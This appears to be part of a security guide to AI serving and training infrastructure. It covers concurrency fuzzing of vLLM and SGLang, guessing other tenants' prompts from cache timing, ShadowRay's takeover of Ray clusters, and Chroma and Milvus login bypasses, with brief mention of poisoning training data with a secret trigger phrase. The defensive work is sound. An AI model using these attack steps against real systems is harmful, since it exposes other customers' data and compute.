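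### Testing with overlapping requests

A test that sends one request at a time can't find faults that depend on which requests the server processes together. Tests that look only for crashes also miss many bugs. Liu and colleagues found that more than 35% of 929 bugs in five inference engines showed up in other ways, such as wrong output or slow replies.

Zhao and colleagues built a fuzzer called GRIEF to find such faults. A fuzzer generates many test inputs and keeps changing the ones that produce unusual behaviour. Each GRIEF input is a timed trace, a schedule for sending, cancelling and disconnecting many valid requests, whereas most fuzzers change the content of a single input. GRIEF shifts the timing, adds or removes events, and splices traces together, for instance so that a burst of requests arrives just after another trace has filled the cache.

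Language models vary their answers, so GRIEF has to separate faults from random variation:

- It looks for visible problems, such as timeouts, long delays or changed answers.
- It replays the suspicious trace with the randomness turned off and finds the first token that differs from the original answer. If the replay rates the two tokens as almost equally likely, GRIEF dismisses the difference. If the original token was clearly less likely, GRIEF treats the difference as a real fault.
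- For some faults, it also follows what the server does with each cache block. It reports an irregularity only if at least two thirds of the repeat runs show it.

Zhao and colleagues ran GRIEF for eight hours on vLLM and eight on SGLang, using Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model. Of the 15 potential flaws they reported, two have CVE numbers. However, the study's own table adds up to only 13:

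| Type of flaw | vLLM | SGLang | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted state or broken isolation | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Severe slowdown | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Crash or hang | 1 | 1 | 1 |

*New Tool Reveals Hidden Security Risks in AI Systems*, a University of Maryland notice about the research, gives the total as 16. The number of confirmed flaws is the most reliable of these figures. Because the tests used a small model and a fast GPU, overload alone is unlikely to explain the faults. The tests can't show how often such faults occur in commercial services.

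### Answers that change alongside another request

One vLLM flaw made the server reuse outdated cache data. To measure the effect, Zhao and colleagues gave a larger model, Qwen3-8B, arithmetic problems under three conditions: alone, alongside an ordinary request, and alongside a request that triggers the flaw. One problem was to add 24, 48 and 15 baby outfits. The model answered 87 in all ten trials run alone, but in all ten run alongside the triggering request, it left out the 24 and answered 63. Its written steps were still fluent, and the server reported no error.

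The attacker couldn't choose what the wrong answer would be. Three unrelated trigger texts produced identical output, so the flaw doesn't appear to copy one customer's text into another's reply, although the study describes one symptom as a value "copied from another request".

It isn't settled whether this is a security flaw. GCVE (2026) lists it as CVE-2026-7141, affecting vLLM up to version 0.19.0, and marks it as disputed. Tenable's *CVE-2026-7141* includes a third party's suggestion that vLLM may have grouped the requests differently, which can change the calculation. The identical outputs would fit that explanation. But the answers stayed the same alongside ordinary requests, and Zhao and colleagues list all seven flaws of this type as confirmed. OSV's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026) gives it a low severity score of 2.9.

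The proposed patch didn't fix the problem, so operators can't rely on it. The customer gets a wrong answer in either case. A provider whose customers need exact answers can turn off the randomness, send the server a set of test questions with known answers, both on their own and under mixed load, and compare the results.

Another vLLM flaw could expose other users' data more directly. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-53923*, when vLLM unpacked compressed weights from a GGUF file, it could reserve memory for a whole tensor but fill only part of it. The rest kept its old contents, which might include data from other users' requests. The flaw affects versions from 0.5.5 until 0.23.1rc0, so updating removes it.

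### Stalls and delayed crashes

In another of Zhao and colleagues' vLLM tests, eight clients sent ordinary requests and normally received their first token in about 12 milliseconds. A ninth client then began sending the same valid request repeatedly, one at a time. Over the next 47 minutes, only 16 of the other clients' requests received a first token, with a median wait of 18.8 seconds. After that, none did. The study reports a 1,361-fold slowdown. The server reported no errors, and speeds returned to normal once the ninth client stopped.

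Engineers call this a noisy-neighbour problem. The attacker's request created so much work for the main processor that the operating system kept interrupting vLLM's central loop, which issues work for every customer, so the GPU sat idle between steps. A fairer queue inside vLLM wouldn't have helped, because the queue can't advance while the loop isn't running. A limit on simultaneous requests wouldn't have helped either, because the attacker needed only one request.

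Zhao and colleagues withheld the exact request, but they call the attack "multi-completion interference", which suggests that it asked for many answers at once. vLLM's `n` setting does this, with a default maximum of 16,384 answers per request. vLLM's developers suggest a limit of 64 or 128 for public services. Operators can set this with `VLLM_MAX_N_SEQUENCES`, then check that the server refuses a request above the limit. An alarm on the time to first token would also have caught this attack, which an alarm that only counts errors would have missed.

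The `n` limit covers only one way to slow a server. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026) describes an attack on the scheduler, which decides which requests run next. It reports average slowdowns of up to 20 to 280 times for the first token, at 30 to 40% lower cost to the attacker than earlier methods.

GRIEF also found a crash in SGLang within about two minutes. The trace contained 53 events and combined four conditions:

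- eleven requests to the base model nearly filled the cache;
- the prompts had very different lengths;
- requests for the base model and two adapters arrived together;
- six requests for one adapter arrived within a few milliseconds.

SGLang could handle each condition separately, but together they made the scheduler's list of active adapters differ from the adapters SGLang had loaded. A later batch then failed a safety check, which shut the server down. The same trace crashed a fresh server in about ten seconds.

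The server completed other requests between the trigger and the crash, so the last entries in its log looked normal. To investigate such a crash, an operator needs the arrival time, length and adapter of every recent request. The operator can record these without storing the prompts.

### Guessing a prompt from the speed of a reply

A server skips some of the work for a cached prefix, so the first token arrives sooner. An attacker can therefore test a guess at another customer's prompt by sending it and timing the reply. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) used this method to recover prompts one token at a time.

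In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) tested a model with 7 billion parameters and found that, with a shared prefix of 2,119 tokens, the first token took 149.6 ms without the cache and 32.8 ms with it. Addagada also notes that vLLM 0.26.0 no longer accepts single-token blocks, which makes the original search impractical. With 16-token blocks, an attacker has to guess 16 tokens at once, and a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>83</sup> combinations. But many business prompts follow a template, and an attacker may know everything in it except one field.

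Suppose several firms share a vLLM server. One of them uses a prompt with a four-digit employee number and about 2,100 tokens of standard text about sick leave. A customer at another firm knows the text and wants to find out which employees have asked about it. If every cached token saves the same amount of time, Addagada's measurements give these results:

| Position of the number | Right guess | Wrong guess |
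|---|---|---|
| At the start | About 33 ms | About 150 ms |
| At the end | About 33 ms | About 34 ms |

When the number is at the start of the prompt, a wrong guess changes the first block and therefore every later hash, so the server has to process the whole prompt. Trying all 10,000 numbers one after another would take about 25 minutes, but checking for one employee would take a single request.

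With the number at the end, even a wrong guess reuses all the standard text. The right guess saves one more block, or about 0.9 ms, which ordinary network delays would usually hide.

The attacker gets only one useful attempt at each number, because the guess itself enters the cache and a second attempt would be fast whether or not the guess was right. A long search also fills the cache and may push out the entry the attacker is looking for. These limits make it hard to reconstruct a long prompt, but they hardly affect someone who wants to check one name or account number.

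Moving the number to the end isn't a reliable defence. Many services report how many tokens came from the cache, and an attacker can read that count without timing anything.

### Audits of commercial services

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. One account sent a long string of random letters, and another sent a string with the same opening. If the second reply was consistently faster than replies to new strings, the accounts shared a cache. They detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared the cache across all customers. After they reported the results, at least five providers made changes.

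Gateways can undo this separation. OpenRouter, a commercial gateway, normally sends its customers' requests to model providers under its own account, so each provider treats them as one customer. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025. All three kept accounts apart when customers connected directly. Through OpenRouter, Groq reported cached tokens in every test between different customers, OpenAI reported them in 4.8% of tests, and Fireworks showed a clear difference in timing. The sharing stopped when customers gave OpenRouter their own provider keys.

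*KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found that none of five open-source gateways, including LiteLLM, gave each customer a separate provider key by default. When customers shared a key, all five gateways let one customer detect another's cached prompts at both OpenAI and Anthropic. On OpenRouter, the paper found sharing between accounts for 12 of 28 popular models. Results for another 11 were inconclusive, and four were not tested.

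Sun and colleagues also planted a sequence of eight words through a second account and recovered it using a program that scored guesses without access to the sequence. Each word was one of four known options, and the experiment took 258 requests, including controls. With 2,048 options per word, the same method would need 98,370 requests. Confirming a known text is therefore a realistic threat, but recovering an unknown one is much harder and depends on stable routing and precise token counts.

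### Comparing the defences

A cache salt is a value that vLLM adds to the hash of the first block. Requests with different salts can't reuse each other's cached data, so giving every tenant its own salt effectively gives it a separate cache. The gateway should calculate the salt from the customer's login and a secret key, and replace any value the customer sends. When Sun and colleagues let customers choose a similar value, customers who picked the same one could share a cache again. One LiteLLM route dropped the salt field altogether.

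vLLM's documentation describes salts as protection "without compromising performance". That is true only if tenants have little text in common. Sun and colleagues replayed 5,713 requests that began with long public instructions, and full separation raised the modelled cost to between 2.29 and 3.14 times the original. Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, found that separation slowed the median first token by about 45% on a model with 14 billion parameters at moderate load.

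Most of this overhead comes from processing the same public text again for each tenant. Adding the salt after that text would avoid the repeated processing, and in Sun and colleagues' replay the overhead was then only 1.7 to 2.5%. vLLM can't do this yet, because it always adds the salt to the first block. The operator would also have to be sure the shared text contains nothing private.

Another approach is to hide the difference in timing. Random delays are a weak version of this. In Addagada's simulation, they stopped an attack that compared patterns of response times but had no effect on one that checked whether a particular text was cached. Yan and Zhang's Mirage delays replies more selectively:

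1. It counts how many different continuations each account tries after a sensitive opening.
2. The first continuation gets a reply at normal speed.
3. If a second follows quickly, Mirage delays the reply until an uncached prompt would probably have been answered.
4. It delays every later token by the same amount, since holding back only the first would release the next few in a burst.

The GPU can work on other requests during the delay, and Mirage handled up to 1.6 times as many requests as full separation. But an attacker needs only one free guess to check a single employee. Operators can reduce the allowance to zero, but that also slows the first legitimate request. Mirage doesn't hide the reported count of cached tokens, so the provider would have to remove or disguise it.

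| Defence | What it protects against | Main cost | On by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| A salt or separate cache for each tenant | Cache hits between tenants | Repeated processing of shared text | No, in vLLM |
| Padding of delays | Most guessing by timing | Slower replies to suspicious requests | No; a research prototype |
| Separate servers | Stalls, crashes, mixed-up state and timing leaks between tenants | Another copy of the weights, and more idle hardware | No |
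| Confidential computing | A machine's owner reading the memory | Some encryption overhead | No |

Confidential computing encrypts a program's memory while it runs, which helps a provider that rents machines from an owner it doesn't fully trust. It doesn't separate two customers of the same inference server, because both use the same program and cache, and an attacker can still time the replies.

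Only separate servers also prevent the stalls and crashes, but each server needs its own copy of the weights, which makes them expensive for small customers. A provider could reserve separate servers for customers with sensitive data or strict speed requirements, and use salts and request limits for everyone else.

Hosted services differ in when they cache prompts and how they separate customers' caches. W&B caches prompts automatically on supported models and lets customers control the separation with a salt. Anthropic caches prompts in its Messages API only on request, but always caches them for its Managed Agents, for five minutes by default. Google Cloud limits each cache of Claude prompts to one customer project. Sun and colleagues report that OpenAI separates caches by organisation and Anthropic's own service separates them by workspace, with at most 100 workspaces per organisation.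 A gateway with more than 100 customers therefore can't give each its own workspace within one organisation.

### Checking the separation

Sun and colleagues' test needs two accounts and a service that reports cached tokens. The tester creates two long, random texts, each well over 1,024 tokens, because some services don't cache shorter prompts.

| Request | Cached tokens if the accounts share a cache | Cached tokens if they don't |
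|---|---|---|
| Account A sends text 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Account B sends text 1 | 1,408 | 0 |
| Account A repeats text 1 | 1,408 | 1,408 |
| Account B sends text 2 | 0 | 0 |

The number 1,408 comes from the researchers' tests with OpenAI and will vary with the length of the text. If account A's repeat shows no cached tokens, the cache wasn't working and the test proves nothing. The tester should repeat the check for every model and every route through the gateway, including the backup routes it uses when a provider fails, because not every route may keep customers apart.

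## Securing training clusters and their job schedulers

A job scheduler is designed to run the code its users submit, unlike an inference server, which should treat user input as data. Anyone who can submit a job to a training cluster therefore controls its machines and can read the training data, weights and keys on them.

### What Ray does with a job

Ray is an open-source scheduler maintained by Anyscale. A Ray cluster has one head machine and any number of worker machines. A developer sends the head a command to run a program, usually through the dashboard's port, 8265. The head starts the program on a free machine, and the program can then spread its tasks over the rest of the cluster.

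An outsider who reaches Ray's ports can do the same without exploiting a programming error. According to Ray's security guide, they can submit a job, call the dashboard's web interface, or send an object in cloudpickle format. Ray also doesn't separate the jobs on a cluster or limit what each developer may do there. Ray's developers tell operators to use a separate cluster for any work that must be isolated.

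### The missing login

In 2023, the security company Bishop Fox reported that Ray had no login, so anyone who could reach the job interface could run code (CVE-2023-48022). SecurityWeek's *Two-Year-Old Ray AI Framework Flaw Exploited in Ongoing Campaign* gives the flaw a severity score of 9.8. It was one of five reported flaws that became public that November. Anyscale announced in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) that it had fixed the other four. It left this one unfixed because it did not consider the missing login a bug and believed Ray should run only on a network that untrusted machines can't reach.

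Wiz's *CVE-2023-48022* dates the first attacks to September 2023, two months before the flaw became public. The security company Oligo revealed the attacks in March 2024 and called the campaign ShadowRay. Attackers had taken over hundreds of clusters, each with hundreds to thousands of servers, to mine cryptocurrency and steal data and passwords. Anyscale responded with a tool that checks whether a cluster's ports are open to the internet.

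### ShadowRay 2.0

Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, describe a second campaign that Oligo found in November 2025. Different attackers were behind it, and they may have been active since September 2024. The attack worked as follows:

1. The attackers sent a tiny job to Ray servers across the internet. Any server that ran it contacted an address the attackers were watching, which told them it was vulnerable.
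2. They submitted larger jobs to those servers. When a job failed, they read the error message in Ray's own job log and corrected the program.
3. Ray lets a developer choose which machine runs a task. The attackers listed all the machines in the cluster and sent a task to each.
4. Infected machines downloaded the newest version of the malware from GitLab, a code-sharing site, every 15 minutes. The malware ran under names that looked like parts of Linux.
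5. Infected clusters sent the test job to other Ray servers, and the process started again.

The attackers mostly mined cryptocurrency. One program claimed only 60% of a cluster's processors so the owner would be less likely to notice. On some machines, Ray's dashboard showed no GPU activity while a hidden program occupied 23.9 GB of GPU memory. An operator who suspects an intrusion should therefore check the GPUs with NVIDIA's `nvidia-smi` command instead of the dashboard.

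The attackers also used clusters to flood other servers with traffic and stole the administrator password of a company's production database. Another victim had a network drive with a 240 GB archive of source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz show that the attackers could reach the archive, but not that they copied it.

GitLab removed the attackers' account on 5 November. The attackers moved to GitHub by 10 November, and when GitHub blocked them a week later, they had a new account within two hours.

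Oligo, which sells software to detect such attacks, counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet. Lumelsky and Elbaz confirmed only that "a portion" of these were vulnerable or already taken over, and some were decoys, so reports that all of them were compromised are wrong. The apparent growth from a few thousand servers in early 2024 is also uncertain. Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) counted only 315 affected hosts that March, so the count evidently depends heavily on the method, as it does for Ollama.

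### An optional login and a rejected CVE

Ray 2.52.0, released on 26 November 2025, added a login that uses a token, a secret value shared by every machine and user of a cluster. Saglam (2025), writing for Anyscale in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, acknowledged that Ray had lacked a layer of protection and that relying on the network alone was "not ideal" for shared or cloud-hosted clusters. The login was off unless the operator set `RAY_AUTH_MODE=token`, although the post describes it as "opt-out", which would mean it was on by default.

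VulnCheck gave this default its own number, CVE-2025-34351, on the day of the release. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* scores it 9.3. According to NVD, VulnCheck withdrew the number six days later, on 2 December, at the request of MITRE, which runs the CVE catalogue. The stated reasons were that it "did not identify a valid vulnerability" under Anyscale's security model and that it conflicted with CVE-2023-48022, an older entry that covers the same open interface and remains in the catalogue, marked as disputed.

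### An attack through a developer's browser

Version 2.52.0 also fixed CVE-2025-62593, which affected developers who ran Ray on their own laptops. A local copy of Ray normally accepts connections only from the laptop itself, but these can include connections made by code in a web page open in the laptop's browser.

The attack uses DNS rebinding. A developer opens a malicious page, or an ordinary page with a malicious advertisement. The page's domain name first points to the attacker's server, and the attacker then points it to the address of the developer's laptop. Because the name hasn't changed, the browser treats both as the same website and lets the page send requests to Ray.

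Ray tried to block browsers by rejecting any request whose User-Agent header began with "Mozilla", as it does in all common browsers. Firefox and Safari, unlike Chrome, let a page change that header, so the page could submit a job and Ray would run it. OSV's *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025) scores the flaw 9.4 and adds that a page could also attack Ray clusters elsewhere on the company's network through the employee's browser.

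On 17 August 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the Ray flaw CVE-2025-62593 to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Federal agencies had until 20 August to update Ray or stop using it, according to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*. Anyscale accepted the listing as accurate in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026), but the post gives no details of any attack.

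The first fix missed one kind of request. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2271* (2026) explains that a web page could still delete jobs or shut down the model-serving component in Ray versions up to 2.53.0. Version 2.54.0 fixed this, so it is the oldest version worth running, even on a laptop.

### Today's default

Whether Ray asks for a token depends on its version and on how someone starts it:

| Ray version | Login |
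|---|---|
| Before 2.52.0 | Not available |
| 2.52.0 to 2.58 | Available, but off by default |
| 2.59 and 2.60 | On when a script starts its own local cluster; otherwise it depends on how the cluster starts |
| 2.61 | On for every cluster unless the operator disables it |

Ray's newest release on PyPI, Python's public package index, was still 2.60.1 in late November 2026. Operators usually start a multi-machine cluster with the command `ray start --head`. In 2.59 and 2.60, according to Ray's documentation, this command turns on the login only if it finds an existing token. Otherwise, Ray prints a warning and starts without a login. The clusters that ShadowRay attacked often had several machines, so the new default does not yet reliably protect such clusters.

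Older versions will also remain in use for some time. pepy.tech's *ray*, a download statistics page from autumn 2026, attributes 53.5% of a quarter's downloads to eight versions from 2.53.0 to 2.58.0. These figures include automated downloads and don't measure how many clusters run each version.

### Is a documented unsafe default a flaw?

Anyscale argues that Ray is meant to run any program a user submits, so a bug that lets someone who can already send requests to the dashboard run a program gives them no new ability. In its view, the security boundary that matters lies outside the cluster, and the documentation tells operators to build one there. Anyscale also feared that people would trust a login too much and neglect the network. That fear is reasonable, since some LiteLLM operators never replaced the example key. Ray's users also all share one token, which never expires and travels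 unencrypted unless the operator adds encryption.

The critics reply that many operators don't follow the documentation, and that a product should be judged by how people use it. They also object to the effects of the "disputed" label. Companies ordinarily deal with a flaw by installing a fixed version, but here there was none. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) made this worse by listing only versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0 as affected, so a scanner that relied on this record would not have flagged the many later versions that behaved the same way.

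The browser attack is probably the critics' best evidence. Its victims ran Ray on a laptop, as the developers intended, and had not exposed it to the internet, but a web page still got inside the boundary. Saglam agrees that a token would have stopped the attack, because the page could not have read or guessed it.

Anyscale was right that a login can't replace an isolated network, but that is a reason to have both. Adding a login also turned out to take little work, since Ray can create a local token by itself. Other Ray products already had safer defaults. Anyscale's hosted clusters required a login in 2023, and Red Hat's *Implementing best practices* describes a platform that isolates Ray clusters and requires a login by default. No one can know how many victims a login would have saved, because some operators would have turned it off. An open Ray port without a login belongs on a provider's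 list of urgent repairs, however the catalogue describes it.

### Notebooks, trackers, web panels and containers

Training setups usually include other software besides Ray that runs code or stores results. A notebook server such as Jupyter, for example, lets a developer write code in a web page and run it on the server. Jupyter asks for a token or password by default, but people sometimes turn this off for convenience, which lets anyone who can reach the page run commands on the server. Saved notebooks also keep the output of earlier commands, so a customer record or key that a developer once printed may still be in the file.

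An experiment tracker, such as MLflow, records the settings and results of each training run. It often stores the finished models too, with a label for the version that should go into production. MLflow's built-in login is optional. An intruder who can write to the tracker may be able to make the production servers load a different model by moving the label, without having access to the servers themselves.

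LLaMA-Factory has a web panel that lets people fine-tune a model by filling in a form. In versions up to 0.9.3, a user could run code through this form by entering the location of a malicious checkpoint, a saved copy of a model in training, because the program opened it with Python's unrestricted pickle reader (CVE-2025-53002). Version 0.9.4 fixed this, but the panel still starts training jobs on request, so it needs a login.

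Many providers run each job in a container to isolate it from the rest of the machine. Containers get GPU access through the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which runs a setup program on the host machine with administrator rights. In July 2025, Wiz disclosed that this setup program accepted environment variables from the container's image (CVE-2025-23266). One of these variables makes Linux load extra code before a program starts. A customer could put malicious code in an image, set the variable to load it, and have the host run it with administrator rights.

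The flaw was most dangerous for providers that let customers bring their own images, because one customer could reach every other job on the machine. Version 1.17.8 of the toolkit fixed it, and `nvidia-ctk --version` shows the installed version. Containers on one machine share its operating system, so customers who don't trust each other need separate virtual machines or separate hardware in case a similar flaw appears.

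| Component | What an intruder could steal | What an intruder could alter |
|---|---|---|
| Notebook server | Code, data samples, keys in saved output | Training programs and test data |
| Experiment tracker | Finished models, records of what worked | Test results, or the choice of production model |
| Fine-tuning panel | Uploaded training examples, fine-tuned weights | Training settings, or the dataset for the next run |
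| Host machine, after a container escape | Every job's data, weights and credentials | Any running job and any checkpoint it can write |

### Protecting checkpoints and training data

A training program saves checkpoints so it can continue after a crash. Each checkpoint contains the current weights and usually the other numbers the program needs to resume. Someone who copies a late checkpoint gets most of the value of the finished model.

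Alteration is harder to notice than theft. If an intruder replaces a checkpoint and the job later restarts from it, training continues from the intruder's weights, and every later checkpoint includes the change. If the file is a pickle, opening it may also run the intruder's code. An intruder could also add training examples that teach the model to respond to a secret phrase, and deleting those examples after the model has trained on them would not remove what it had learned.

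Write-once storage prevents anyone from changing or deleting a file until a set date. Large cloud companies offer it under names such as "object lock". A training job that saves its checkpoints there can add new ones but can't change or delete earlier ones, so an intruder with full control of the job can't destroy the last good copy. The provider should also keep a hash of each checkpoint and data file somewhere the job can't write, and check the files against these hashes before resuming a job or releasing a model.

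Locking checkpoints lets the provider go back to one from before an intrusion, if it can work out when the intrusion happened, but it doesn't prevent a compromised job from writing a bad checkpoint. It also takes up storage. The weights of Llama-3-70B fill 140 GB, so saving them every hour for a week would take about 23.5 TB, and the other data needed to resume training would add considerably more. To save space, a provider can lock hourly checkpoints for a few days and keep only one a day for longer.

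### Setting up a cluster

Suppose the company with the leave-policy chatbot wants to fine-tune a model on employees' past questions, using Ray on four rented machines. It could set up the cluster in this order:

1. The company puts the machines on a private network, and makes the dashboard listen on a private address. Developers reach it through SSH, an encrypted connection that requires their own key. The firewall also blocks outgoing connections, except to the company's own stores of data, packages and models. ShadowRay's attackers found victims by making them contact an outside address, so a cluster that couldn't do so would not have shown up in that search.
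2. It installs the newest version of Ray, creates a token with `ray get-auth-token --generate`, and copies the token file to all four machines. It then sets `RAY_AUTH_MODE=token` on each of them, so that Ray refuses to start if the token is missing.
3. It gives each job its own credentials. Ray doesn't keep jobs apart, so this works only if each job also has its own cluster. KubeRay, which runs Ray on Kubernetes, can create a separate token for each cluster or job, as Saglam explains. The storage credential for this job can read the employees' questions and add checkpoints to one folder, but has no access to other teams' data.
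4. It removes all standing cloud keys, meaning keys that work until somebody revokes them. The cloud company's identity service issues temporary ones instead. A program on the machine can still request a fresh key while the job runs, so the permissions have to be narrow as well.
5. It sends checkpoints to write-once storage, and makes the training data read-only. The job's credentials can't change either setting.

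The company should test the cluster before loading any real data. A scan from outside should find no open ports. Anyscale's port checker can help, but Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* cautions that an "OK" result does not prove Ray is unreachable, because a firewall may forward a different outside port to it. The checker also needs to contact an outside server, which the firewall rules would block unless the company runs that server itself.

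To test the login, a developer submits a harmless job without the token. Ray should reject it with a message about a "missing authentication token". The developer then uses the token to submit a job that tries to open an outside website, read another team's data, and overwrite an old checkpoint. All three attempts should fail.

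## Controlling access to a vector database

Copying documents into a vector database doesn't copy the access rules of the systems they came from. The provider has to control who can connect to the database and decide again which documents each user may read.

### Collections, metadata, indexes and tenants

Vector databases group their records into collections, which resemble the tables of an ordinary database. PyPI's *Chroma* shows records with an ID, a text, its embedding, and metadata, which are labels such as the document's source. A query can include a condition on the metadata, for instance that the source must be the staff handbook. Document permissions usually depend on such conditions.

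Comparing a question with every record takes too long in a large collection, so the database builds an index. A common type, HNSW, links each vector to some of its neighbours. A search starts at one vector and follows links to vectors closer to the question. It examines only a small part of the collection, so it can miss some of the nearest records. Recall is the share of the nearest records that the search finds.

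Some vector databases also divide their contents among tenants. In Chroma, a tenant has databases, which hold collections. This keeps customers' data separate only if the server checks the tenant on every request.

### Default logins

By default, most of these databases give access to anyone who can reach them. The table describes servers that a provider runs itself.

| Database | Login by default | What the operator can add |
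|---|---|---|
| Chroma | None | Passwords or tokens on the Python server; a proxy in front of the Rust server |
| Milvus | None | Users and roles, after replacing the publicly known password of the `root` account |
| Qdrant | None | A key, a read-only key, or tokens limited to certain collections |
| Weaviate | None; anonymous access is on | Keys or the company's own sign-in system, with roles |
| pgvector | Whatever PostgreSQL requires, usually a password | Permissions for each table or row |

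pgvector is safer at the start because it is an extension of PostgreSQL, an older general-purpose database. PostgreSQL has its own user accounts and normally accepts connections only from its own machine.

An operator can test the login by requesting the list of collections without a valid key. Two flaws from 2026 show that a server can pass this test and still be open.

### ChromaToast

Chroma has two servers, one written in Python and one in Rust. *ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth* (Tonglet, 2026) describes a flaw in the Python server (CVE-2026-45829) that lets a stranger run code on it even when the operator has set up a login. Tonglet works for HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45829* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 10, the highest possible.

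The flaw comes from a convenience. Whoever creates a collection can name the embedding model it should use, and the server fetches that model from Hugging Face. An attack works as follows:

1. The attacker publishes a model that includes a malicious Python file.
2. Without logging in, the attacker asks the server to create a collection with this model, and sets `trust_remote_code` to true, which permits the model's own code to run.
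3. The server checks only that each setting is a simple value, such as a number or a true/false choice. This one passes.
4. The server downloads the model and runs the Python file.
5. The server checks the login and rejects the request.

The attacker's code can then read the keys and documents that the server can read, while the log shows only a failed request.

Lammerts (2026) confirmed this in *CVE-2026-45829*, using version 1.5.9 with token login switched on. The server refused an ordinary request without the token, but ran the code in a malicious request that also lacked it. The attack needs two optional packages, `sentence-transformers` and `transformers`, which Lammerts says most self-hosted servers have.

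Tonglet wrote to Chroma's security address on 17 February 2026, tried other addresses a week later, went through an industry group on 5 March, and tried all of these channels again on 16 April. HiddenLayer had received no reply when it published the flaw on 18 May. According to SecurityWeek's *Unpatched ChromaDB Vulnerability Can Lead to Server Takeover*, an independent researcher, Azraelxuemo, had reported it in November 2025 and also heard nothing. Lammerts writes that HiddenLayer reported it that November and Chroma acknowledged it in December, but has probably mixed up the two reports. By either account, Chroma had at least three months' notice before publication.

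Of the exposed Chroma servers that Tonglet found through the search engine Shodan, 73% ran version 1.0.0 or later, the versions in which the Python server has the ChromaToast flaw. SecurityWeek reports this as the share of Chroma servers on the internet that the flaw affects. But the command `chroma run` and the official Docker images have used the Rust server since 1.0.0, and that server is not vulnerable. The real share is therefore lower, perhaps much lower, and nobody has published it.

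Chroma had still not released a fixed version in the autumn. Snyk's *chromadb* page, from about October, lists 1.5.9, published on 5 May, as the newest version and dates the last code change to three months earlier. Chroma's description on PyPI still gives Monday as the regular release day for new versions.

Operators therefore have to protect themselves. Moving to the Rust server removes the flaw, but that server has no built-in login, so it needs a proxy that requires one. A proxy also protects the Python server by blocking requests without a valid key before they reach Chroma. Blocking connections from the server to Hugging Face stops the easiest form of the attack, but an attacker who can place files on the machine could still load a model from disk.

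Operators can tell which server is running by how it starts. In current versions, `chroma run` starts the Rust server, while a `uvicorn` process that loads `chromadb.server.fastapi` is the Python server. Signs of an attack on the Python server include unexplained connections to Hugging Face and new folders in `~/.cache/huggingface/modules/transformers_modules`.

### Chroma's other flaws

HiddenLayer published five more Chroma flaws on 12 June. All of them require a login, but this does little to protect a provider whose customers have accounts.

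| Flaw | What a logged-in user can do | Server and first affected version | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-45833 | Run code by changing a collection's embedding model | Python, 0.4.17 | 9.4 |
| CVE-2026-45830 | Read or change any collection whose ID they know | Python, 0.4.17 | 8.8 |
| CVE-2026-8828 | The same | Rust, 1.0.0 | 8.8 |
| CVE-2026-45831 | Use their permissions in every tenant | Python, 0.5.0 | 8.8 |
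| CVE-2026-45832 | Avoid tenant checks through an older interface | Python, 0.5.0 | 8.8 |

HiddenLayer's *Post-Authentication RCE via update_collection* (2026) describes the most serious flaw. When a user changes a collection, the server checks the login first but then loads whatever model the user names. Moving the login check would fix ChromaToast but not this flaw, which also requires the server to reject `trust_remote_code`. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3814* (2026) still listed no fixed version in September.

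Lammerts describes a variant that attacks other users instead of the server. A logged-in attacker saves the malicious model setting in a collection. When a colleague next uses that collection, the Chroma software on the colleague's machine loads the model. Fixing the server's login check doesn't prevent this, because the colleague's software uses the settings it receives without checking them.

The other four flaws concern tenants. HiddenLayer's *RBAC Authorization Bypass* (2026) reports that Chroma's only built-in system of roles checks whether a user may read data, but not which tenant's data they may read. According to a comment in the code, the system doesn't support permissions for particular resources. An operator could write a better system, but HiddenLayer's *V1 API Tenant Isolation Bypass via Null Tenant/Database Context* (2026) shows that the older V1 interface never passes a request's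 tenant to the permission check, and operators can't switch V1 off.

Red Hat's *CVE-2026-45832* scores the V1 flaw slightly lower, at 8.1, and states that the flaw doesn't let anyone run code. Red Hat's own products include the vulnerable package but don't run the Python server by default, so a scan that finds `chromadb` on a machine doesn't prove that the machine is vulnerable.

The flaw with collection IDs came from a deliberate choice by Chroma's developers. HiddenLayer's *Cross-Tenant Data Access via IDOR in Collection Lookup* (2026) quotes a comment in which they reason that the server needn't check the tenant because an ID already identifies one collection. But an ID doesn't show that the user may open the collection. IDs are long and hard to guess, but they are part of the web address of each request and so end up in logs. A second HiddenLayer advisory with the same title reports the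 same mistake in the Rust server, including the code behind Chroma's own hosted service.

Moving to the Rust server therefore ends exposure to ChromaToast but doesn't keep customers' data separate. Until Chroma fixes the lookup, a provider with several customers should run a separate Chroma server for each. A cheaper option is to let only the provider's own application connect to Chroma and have it choose the collection based on the customer's login, rather than accept an ID from the customer.

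### Milvus's management port

Milvus opens port 9091 for metrics and management, in addition to the ports for ordinary requests. OSV's *GHSA-7ppg-37fh-vcr6* (2026) reports that Milvus also served its whole web interface on this port without requiring a login, even if the operator had enabled logins on the main ports (CVE-2026-26190). Anyone who reached port 9091 could read or delete collections, create users and change passwords.

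A debugging page on the same port required a password, but the default was a publicly known value from Milvus's settings. The page let callers read storage keys and password hashes, stop part of the service, and write files to the server, which may have let them run code. Changing the default value protected the debugging page but not the rest of the port.

Versions 2.5.27 and 2.6.10 fix both problems. The flaw, which has a severity score of 9.8, was the second such failure in three months. OSV's *GHSA-mhjq-8c7m-3f7p* (2025) describes the first, a November flaw that let attackers bypass the login and gain full administrative access.

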